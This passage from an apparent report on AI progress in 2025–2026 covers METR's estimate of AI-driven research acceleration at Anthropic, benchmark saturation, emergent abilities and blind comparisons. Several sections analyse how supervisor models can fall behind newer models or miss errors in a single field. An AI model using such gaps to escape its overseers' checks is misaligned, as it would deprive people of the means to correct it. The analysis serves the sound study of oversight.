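The size of the productivity gain was also in dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI being worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical employees work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and writing. The article calls a gain that large very unlikely, and Greenblatt estimated about 1.6 times. The models that could have helped build Mythos Preview were also older and weaker, so help from AI probably explains little of the April step.

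Todd listed results that would help settle the question. One was whether Mythos Preview would reach six hours on METR's 80% time horizon, but the later figure was about four hours. Another was whether the next releases would also be above trend on Epoch's index. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra all were, but by about two points or less. These results suggest that the industry as a whole is progressing at close to the pace that began with reasoning models.

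### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Data from inside Anthropic showed something different. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, using the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers. It published its findings on 5 November 2026 as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR AECI scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, records of code and of spending on AI agents, and about fifteen interviews. It refused a small number of requests. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

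METR found that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate. A single jump of 5 points would explain only about a third of the extra growth. Scores had been rising by roughly 15 points a year, so growing 1.9 times as fast adds about 14 points in twelve months.

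The estimate is sensitive to how one makes it, as the following results for the same index show.

| Estimate of the change in pace | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR, range under other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its higher figure to including new models that Anthropic had not released. The range in the third row, from EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), is wider than the confidence interval, and at its low end there is hardly any acceleration. The confidence interval covers uncertainty in the data once the analysts have chosen a method, and the choice of method adds more uncertainty.

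The last row may be the most important for judging the industry. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes two explanations METR gives for it. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The first explanation supports the lower ratio, and the second gives more reason to trust Anthropic's own data.

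Based on more than AECI alone, most of the METR staff on the project think that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them. They say their estimate could be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to verify, and because Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could also be too low, since some growth rates had risen further in recent months and AECI had sometimes risen less than the models' usefulness in practice.

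### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR is confident that training compute did not start growing faster. This counts against faster compute growth as an explanation for the year as a whole, though it is the explanation that fits April best. A large increase in compute could still explain Mythos Preview alone, because compute can grow at a steady yearly rate even when one training run is much bigger than several similar-sized runs before it.

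METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. It had no decisive evidence for the 80% figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. The staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. According to EconoTimes, METR found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact training tasks on their own.

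An 80% share of the 1.9-fold acceleration is a factor of about 1.7. Under the formula above, researchers would have to be about four times as productive with AI as without it if *e* is 0.4, and about 17 times as productive with Anthropic's implied value of 0.19. Staff have given estimates of that order, but METR treats them as very weak evidence.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, based his estimate on code output instead. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with him, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. A doubling would speed up progress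 by a factor of 1.3 if *e* is 0.4. Kwa's figure is a lower limit, so it is compatible with METR's guess but is far from enough to establish it.

Whether the true ratio is above or below two matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which links safety measures to what its models can do. The policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets it if capabilities progress, or seem about to progress, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, believes Anthropic has already crossed it.

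The public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report differed on how much AI had sped up the company's research. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic judged in the public version that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic called a factor above two plausible in the private version, although it thought its central estimate of just under two was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

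Readers of METR's assessment have a similar problem. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removal and describe what depended on that evidence, but it concedes that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports the reply of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis in the coming weeks.

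### A second acceleration or a late first one

The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI's help is the right explanation. In a reply to METR in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, he argues that the leading companies have each sped up only once. The industry's faster trend in 2024 came from OpenAI, after it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such change then, but the company's pace roughly doubled in late 2025. If a change of training method doubled OpenAI's pace when agents were too weak to help much with research, the same change could have doubled Anthropic's a year later.

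Epoch AI's public scores allow a rough check. The rates below simply join the first and last model of each period.

| Company | Earlier period | Points a year | Later period | Points a year | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, best model | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 14 | Opus 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | 23 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic, Opus models only | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4.5 | 14 | Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 | 17.5 | 1.3 |
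| OpenAI, split at GPT-5 | o1-mini to GPT-5 | 15 | GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 1.1 |
| OpenAI, split at GPT-5 Pro | o1-mini to GPT-5 Pro | 13 | GPT-5 Pro to GPT-6 Astra | 18 | 1.4 |

Anthropic's acceleration appears on the public index, as nostalgebraist says, but it is much weaker among the Opus models alone. For OpenAI, the result depends on which of two models marks the start of the later period. The two were released two months apart, and their scores differ by 0.3 points. Starting from one shows almost no second acceleration, while starting from the other gives a figure of 1.4, the same as METR's for all developers. The public scores are therefore not enough to determine whether OpenAI has sped up twice.

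The late-start explanation has two difficulties, one with timing and one with compute. Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and it scored 7.5 points above its predecessor. If reasoning caused the break, it is unclear why the pace changed only at the end of that year. Anthropic may have taken that long to apply the method on a large scale, but METR, which saw figures for training compute in many areas, was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause. A better method could still have raised the pace without more compute, which is consistent with METR's judgment that non-AI causes mattered in late 2025.

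Naam reads the OpenAI and Google data on real research tasks as suggesting slower progress. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic because it has not released the same detail, while METR examined only Anthropic. Both sets of evidence could be right if models are improving quickly on well-specified tasks and slowly on messy ones.

### The gap inside the company

The public had not used the newest models in METR's data, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, respectively.

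In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the online forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph. Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, which is about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. dprkay suspects that each is a different checkpoint of the same pretrained model as its public counterpart. Model 4 scored so well that dprkay assumes it belongs to the larger Mythos class. On this reading, Anthropic's graph shows a jump at Mythos Preview, then a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before.

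The blogger thezvi notes that, based on public models alone, one could still describe 2026 as a single step at Mythos Preview followed by a return to the old pace. The newer, unreleased internal models make that description much harder to defend.

The gap between public releases can be larger or smaller than the gap Anthropic's supervisors face. Outsiders saw a step of about 8 points from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic's staff could have tested checkpoints in between. They also had the finished model before its announcement, as shown by Anthropic's chart of its code output, which marks internal access as a separate event.

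The gap looks smaller than it is when outsiders don't know about a company's strongest model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the models might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. By the time outsiders learned this in November, Anthropic had finished training at least two more models.

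A faster pace widens the gap between a supervisor and the newest model, even if the company's checks take no longer than before. Suppose staff need three months to decide whether they can trust a model as a supervisor. At Anthropic's earlier rate of about 15 points a year, the newest model would be almost 4 points ahead of it when they finished. At 29 points a year, the newest model would be more than 7 points ahead, nearly as much as the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The company could keep the gap at 4 points only by finishing its checks in about seven weeks or by slowing development.

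## Does a smooth average hide sudden gains in single abilities?

A general index can rise steadily while the score on one test goes from near zero to nearly full marks within a year. This happened on several closely watched tests in 2025 and 2026. Some of this suddenness would occur even with steady progress, and changes in test conditions account for more of it.

### From index points to test scores

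The ECI is based on an S-shaped curve, on which each extra index point multiplies a model's odds of success on a test by a fixed factor. The size of that factor depends on the test's slope.

Epoch AI has published index values alongside scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of an American school mathematics exam. In that edition of the index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an index value of 130.0 and scored 7% on the exam, while o1 had a value of 140.8 and scored 73%. A logistic curve through these two results has a slope of about 0.33, so a five-point rise in the index multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 5. The same calculation for GSM8K, a set of simpler word problems, gives a slope of about 0.16 between two older models, Falcon-7B and Llama 2 70B.

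| Slope | Score at the start | After 5 points | After 10 points | After 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 3% | 12% |
| 0.33 | 1% | 5% | 21% | 59% |
| 0.33 | 7% | 28% | 67% | 91% |
| 0.33 | 50% | 84% | 96% | 99% |
| 0.16 | 7% | 14% | 27% | 45% |

At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 15 points take about 13 months. A test score that starts at 1% would reach 21% after almost nine months and 59% about four months later, even with capability rising at a constant rate. The median step between record holders, about 2.2 points, adds 18 percentage points to the score in the middle of the steeper curve but only one at the bottom.

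A test has a steep slope when its questions are of similar difficulty. According to *A benchmark is a sensor*, such a test is very sensitive to differences between models, but only in a narrow range of capability. Ho and colleagues warn that several benchmarks saturating in quick succession can therefore be misleading evidence of faster progress.

Real scores also scatter widely around the curve. An April 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.1 without extended thinking both had an index value of 138.6, but Gemini scored 73% on OTIS Mock AIME and Claude scored 40%. On a curve with a slope of 0.33, that difference corresponds to about four index points.

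### Two sets of ARC puzzles

ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025 as a harder successor to the puzzles on which o3's score had jumped. The table combines ARC Prize's leaderboard results with Epoch AI's index values.

| Model | Release | ARC-AGI-2 | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 3% | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 9.9% | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | 37.6% | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | Dec 2025 | 52.9% | 153.3 |
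| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Feb 2026 | 84.6% | – |

GPT-5.2 came out four months after GPT-5 and scored 43 percentage points higher, though its index value was only 3.3 points higher. With a slope of 0.33, that rise would have taken a score from 10% to about 25%. Extra computation explains part of the difference, since ARC Prize put the cost per puzzle at $0.73 for GPT-5 and $1.90 for GPT-5.2. The cost was more than $13 for Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses much more computation on each answer. But Opus 4.5 scored almost four times as high as GPT-5 with the same index value, so general capability is a poor guide to performance on this test.

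ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. A model has to explore, work out the goal and reach it. Its score depends on whether it succeeds and on how few actions it needs.

The result also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every developer, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing long sessions. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

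| Model | Date of result | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Spring 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Jul 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | Jul 2026 | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The first and third rows come from ARC Prize's launch paper for the benchmark, as revised in April, and its July page on Claude Opus 5. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives Sol's score and points out that many reports compared it with Astra's 99.9%, although the two figures come from different harnesses. The like-for-like rise, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large for two months.

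A smooth curve can account for OpenAI's apparent leap, but not for the score of Anthropic's Opus 5. A logistic curve through the results of Opus 4.6 and Astra, which are 12 index points apart, has a slope of about 0.48. It predicts 9% for Sol, close to the actual 7.8%, and 11% for Opus 5, far below the actual 30.2%. With four models, this is only a rough check, and the underlying skill may well have changed abruptly in some games. ARC Prize calls Astra a "noticeable step-function change" and observed a nearly binary pattern in which a leading model generally plays about as efficiently as a person once it works out a game's rules. Using the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels.

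Switching harnesses changed scores about as much as switching models. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 35.2% on the Standard harness and 96.7% on the Provider Adapter. OpenAI had found a similar effect for the previous model in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). If Sol's official score also tripled, it would be about 23%, which would be a fairer comparison with Astra's 99.9%.

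### FrontierMath Tier 4

The hardest tier of FrontierMath originally contained 50 research-level problems, 48 of them private. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, although API errors affected 8 of its 48 attempts. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. In November, Epoch AI let models process or write ten times as much text per problem, because they kept reaching the limit. Gemini 3 Pro then scored 19%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% in March 2026.

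Epoch AI replaced the set on 12 June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports 12 problems corrected and 7 removed, leaving 43. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Two of the 43 problems are public, so this score corresponds to 40 of the 41 private ones.

Faulty problems make the rise from 38% to 97.6% in six months look larger than it was. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* puts the error rate of the original tier at 40%. For its index, Epoch AI rescales scores so that the highest achievable score counts as 100%.

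| Model | Problem set | Reported score | Score after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Original | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% | 21% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Original, larger budget | 19% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original, larger budget | 38% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | 97.6% | – |

By this estimate, GPT-5.4 Pro could already solve 63% of the valid problems. Astra is about 8.5 index points ahead of it, which on a slope of 0.33 would raise that share to about 97%. The last step on this test was therefore about as large as expected from the rise in general capability.

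OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original set, which could have inflated its models' scores. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those 28 problems and 55% of the 20 that Epoch AI had held back.

### A simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, while Mythos Preview averaged 22 and was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

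The average number of steps completed rose from half of the simulation to just over two thirds, while the share of attempts that completed the attack rose from zero to 30%. However, each model made only ten attempts. If both models had the same chance of finishing and three of the twenty attempts succeeded, all three would be Mythos Preview's by chance about one time in ten.

Later results make luck a less likely explanation. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation in 3 of 10 attempts, which the earlier checkpoint had never done. Both checkpoints had the same product name, so a developer that had approved the earlier one would have needed to test again.

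Scores on short, isolated tasks changed less. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview solved over 85% of AISI's apprentice-level tasks, roughly the same as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. It also solved 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI cautions that its simulated networks had no active defenders, so the results don't establish that the model could attack a well-defended organisation.

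### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers had argued about sudden gains long before these tests existed. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extending the smaller models' results. The paper collected dozens of examples. In simple arithmetic, the smaller GPT-3 models scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, and then accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations.

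Wei and colleagues recognised that scoring might partly explain why some gains look sudden. A test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers can hide gradual improvement.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that apparent sudden gains come mainly from how tests are scored. They found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the correct option first. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden rise became smooth. When they used more test questions, they found that even the small models did better than chance. They also made image-recognition networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough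 score.

Their argument is clearest in a ten-step task where one mistake ruins the result. If the steps succeed independently, the chance of completing the task is the product of the chances of success at each step. The same calculation applies to a chain of hand-overs between supervisors.

| Success rate per step | Average number of correct steps | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 | 11% |
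| 85% | 8.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 9 | 35% |
| 95% | 9.5 | 60% |

Raising the success rate on each step by 15 percentage points raises the completion rate by 49 points. If only completed tasks are counted, the model appears to go from usually failing to usually succeeding, even though scoring every step would show modest progress.

AISI's results roughly fit this pattern. If an attempt ends at the first failed step and all 32 steps are equally hard, an average of 16 completed steps implies a success rate of about 95% per step, and an average of 22 implies about 98%. The chance of completing all 32 steps would then rise from 21% to 46%. Under these crude assumptions, halving the failure rate per step could account for a change as large as the one AISI observed.

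Later work found thresholds that remain when the scoring changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On several tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below about 2.2, then began to improve. The threshold remained under scores that give partial credit. The 2.2 figure depends on the training text and on how a model divides text into units, so it does not apply directly to other developers' models.

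Combinations of skills can also have thresholds. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana, Dick and colleagues (2023) trained image generators on simple shapes. The models learned attributes such as colour and size gradually, but the ability to combine them in new ways appeared suddenly because it required every component at once. This is the same multiplication as in the ten-step example, but within a single task.

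Assuming that steps succeed or fail independently is a simplification too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun, Goel and colleagues (2025) gave models the full plan for a long task and asked them only to carry it out. Models made more mistakes when their own earlier mistakes were in their context. Reasoning models largely avoided this, which is another way a change in training can lengthen the tasks a model completes by more than its single-step accuracy would suggest.

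Schaeffer and colleagues were right that a sudden rise in a score is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. The rise can still be important, because completing a task can matter much more than completing most of it. A proof with nine correct steps and one wrong one is invalid, and a network's owner cares a great deal whether an attacker completes the attack.

### Abilities that moved little

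A rising index can also hide abilities that barely improve. Between Claude 3 Opus and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's models gained almost 7 index points in Epoch AI's data, but their score on OTIS Mock AIME rose only from 5% to 9%. With a slope of 0.33, the score should have reached about a third. On the first three tiers of FrontierMath, o3 scored 10% and o1 scored 9%, although o3 was 3.6 points higher on the index. The smaller o4-mini, released on the same day as o3, scored 17%. On WeirdML, progress did not measurably accelerate even with the move to reasoning models.

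Performance on two kinds of mathematics still differed widely in late 2026. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested models on 68 problems that were open as of August 2026, allowing $300 of computation for each. Astra, which had solved nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest tier, scored 3%, or about two problems. A score this low reveals little about how quickly the underlying ability is growing. With a slope of 0.33, a model could gain ten index points while its score rose only from 0.1% to 3%.

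### A supervisor matched only on average

Epoch AI also calculates indexes for single fields, such as mathematics and software engineering, on the same scale as its general index. It gives the example of a model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

Suppose a supervisor is rated 155 in every field, and the next model is rated 157 overall but 162 in mathematics. The overall gap is about the size of a median step. On a mathematics test with a slope of 0.33 where the supervisor scores 50%, the new model would score 91%, compared with 66% if its mathematics had improved only as much as its average. The supervisor might check the new model's other work well and still miss errors in its proofs.

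A developer could use a different supervisor for each field, perhaps an older model with special training in mathematics or security. This reduces the capability gap only in fields where the developer already has a strong specialist it trusts. It helps less with work that mixes fields, and the developer has to test several supervisors instead of one.

False alarms also compound when a supervisor checks long pieces of work. If it wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps, it will raise at least one false alarm on 40% of flawless ten-step arguments. People would have to examine those alarms or tell the supervisor to object less often, in which case it would miss more real errors.

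Scoring individual steps can warn a developer earlier than waiting for a complete success. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half of AISI's simulation, two months before Anthropic announced a model that finished it. No one could have predicted the date of the first complete attack from that average, but it showed that a score of zero complete attacks was no longer reassuring.

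## How large do the steps look to experts and blind judges?

People who compare two models without knowing which is which now see much less difference between successive leading models than they saw between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. This is partly because the steps are smaller, and partly because most questions people ask have become too easy to separate strong models. When professionals judge hours of work instead of a chat answer, the steps look large again.

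### Blind votes and Elo ratings

The Elo formula connects ratings to win rates in blind comparisons:

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−d/400</sup>)

Here *d* is A's rating minus B's. Each 400-point increase in *d* multiplies A's odds of winning by ten, and a tie usually counts as half a win.

| Rating difference | Expected win rate of the stronger model |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
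| 400 | 91% |

OpenAI ran an early test of this kind for its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Human judges compared GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's answers to 5,214 prompts and preferred GPT-4's on 70.2% of them. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 149 Elo points.

The best-known blind comparison is LMArena, a public website. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Companies like to advertise first place, so announcements by LMArena, xAI and Google record how far ahead several models were when they took first place.

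| New leader | Date | Compared with | Lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 | 40 points | 56% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | Nov 2025 | Best model from another company | 31 points | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nov 2025 | Grok 4.1 Thinking | 18 points | 53% |

LMArena called Gemini 2.5 Pro's lead its largest jump ever, yet voters would still have preferred the older models' answers more than 40% of the time. The forecaster Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that GPT-5 had only a slight edge over Gemini when it took first place in August 2025. He argues that current models are all more capable than the typical user's questions require, and that typical voters can't tell a good model from a great one.

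Easy questions can hide a very large step. Suppose only one question in ten is hard enough to separate the two models, the new model wins 90% of those, and votes on the rest split evenly. Its overall win rate is then 54%, a lead of 28 Elo points. On the hard questions alone, its lead would be about 380 points.

LMArena's ratings have other known biases. Voters tend to favour long and neatly formatted answers, and the site publishes rankings that adjust for this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised LMArena for letting some companies test many private versions of a model and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The best score among 27 similar versions is probably due partly to luck, so this practice can create a lead between models that hardly differ.

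### Professionals judging professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tries to avoid the problem of easy questions. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. A typical task took an expert about seven hours. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared one professional's version with the models' versions, without knowing which was which.

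OpenAI reports how often judges rated the model's work as good as or better than the expert's. The first four rows below come from the original study, and the last two come from OpenAI's announcements of those models. The figures for the two oldest models are approximate.

| Model | Release | Wins or ties against human experts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | about 13% |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | about 34% |
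| Claude Opus 4.1 | Aug 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 38.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Dec 2025 | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 83.0% |

The step from o3 to GPT-5 is small on GDPval too. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the odds of a win or tie rose almost fourfold in four months. That would be about 230 Elo points if every tie counted as a win, more than five times LMArena's record jump. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because GDPval compares each model with people, not with the previous model. Still, the ECI rose by only about 3 points over the same period, so a modest step on a general scale can change which of two pieces of work a professional would choose.

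Opus 4.1 beat GPT-5 on GDPval, although GPT-5 held the record on the ECI. OpenAI attributed this to Opus 4.1 doing particularly well on appearance, such as document and slide layout, and said GPT-5 did better on accuracy. A win rate combines the two, but a supervisor has to care more about accuracy.

OpenAI designed and ran the test, and it sells several of the models tested. It published a result in which a competitor came first, which is some reassurance about the original study. But it has also released 220 of the tasks, so any developer can now train its models on similar work. Later scores may therefore overstate progress on jobs that look different. Two human judges agreed with each other only about 71% of the time, so a single verdict depends a good deal on the judge's taste.

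The tasks are also better defined than most jobs. The model gets the instructions and files at the start and submits its work once. Nobody changes the brief halfway through, and the model doesn't have to find out what the client wants. GDPval is good evidence that models now produce finished documents that experts like, but much weaker evidence that they could do those experts' jobs.

### How far results missed the forecasts

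Another way to measure a step is to compare it with what informed people expected. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. On its four questions about AI benchmarks and competitions, the experts gave the eventual outcomes an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. Both groups had expected slower progress. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance of happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2.3%.

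Extending a trend line worked better for GPT-5. Before METR published its result, Wildeford predicted a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% interval from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes. His forecast was too high by five to six weeks of progress at the doubling rate since 2024. He had no inside knowledge of the model, so although the step disappointed much of the public, an outsider could have predicted its size fairly closely from the trend.

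Wildeford writes that o3's results, demonstrated in December 2024, were well beyond what people had anticipated. Some observers then expected reinforcement learning to produce extremely fast progress through 2025. Wildeford takes GPT-5, released that August, as strong evidence against this, because a method that scaled so quickly should have produced a leap by then.

In late 2026, METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before surprised METR's own staff. The blogger Zvi reports this in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Greenblatt's forecast isn't clearly wrong yet, since METR would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3. Zvi was not surprised by METR's estimate,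 and he thinks anyone who was had made a mistake earlier.

These cases don't give a reliable error rate, because they come from different people answering different questions and observers are more likely to remember the misses. They do suggest that surprise is a poor measure of a step's size unless the forecaster wrote down a numerical prediction first.

### Why GPT-4 was a shock and GPT-5 was not

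Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* contrasts the receptions of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Companies such as Duolingo, Stripe and Morgan Stanley built GPT-4 into their products. Soon after its release in March 2023, leading researchers warned that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, and an open letter called for a six-month pause in frontier research. When GPT-5 was released, news outlets asked whether AI had hit a wall, and *New Scientist* wrote of "modest gains".

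Wildeford called GPT-5 incremental on benchmarks and "meh" to experts, but he thought it was a big improvement for ordinary users because it was faster, easier to use and less prone to making things up. He reports that the mathematician Daniel Litt found no noticeable improvement in his mathematical work. Independent tests put GPT-5 slightly below Claude Opus 4.1 at repairing software, and it did not beat Grok 4 on the ARC puzzles.

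Yet GPT-5 was almost 24 index points above GPT-4. Obsolete gives the best explanation, which is that reviewers compared GPT-5 with models only a few months old rather than with GPT-4. One of those models was OpenAI's own o3, which had come out less than four months earlier and was only about 3 points behind. When GPT-4 was reviewed, the best public alternative was GPT-3.5, which was about 13 points behind.

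Familiar benchmarks added to the impression of a slowdown. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-3 had scored 44% and GPT-4 86%, which left GPT-5 little room to improve. On HumanEval, a programming test, GPT-3 scored 0%, GPT-4 67% and GPT-5 93.4%. GPT-5 gained less than half as many points as GPT-4 had, though it cut the share of failures to a fifth. But on SWE-bench Verified, a harder test that uses real software faults, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%.

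The launch was also worse than the model itself, because OpenAI withdrew its older models without warning, had technical problems, and left users unsure which version was answering them. Most users may not have received the full gain either. Wildeford estimated that 98% of ChatGPT's users paid nothing, and it seemed to him at the time that they didn't get the extended thinking that the model's best results depended on.

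The models' names also affected how people reacted to them. Wildeford thinks OpenAI should have called o1 GPT-5, while according to Obsolete, the version of o3 announced in December 2024 would have deserved the name more. If OpenAI had made either choice, the models would have been the same, but GPT-5 would have seemed a much more dramatic advance and the August 2025 release an unremarkable update.

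GPT-6 Astra fits the same explanation. Its gain over GPT-5 was smaller than GPT-5's over GPT-4, but it scored about 6 index points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3. Many reports compared Astra's score there unfairly with Sol's, but a like-for-like comparison also showed a very large gain. Three launches are too few to rule out coincidence, but in each case the reaction followed the gain over the best recent model, not the gain over the previous generation.

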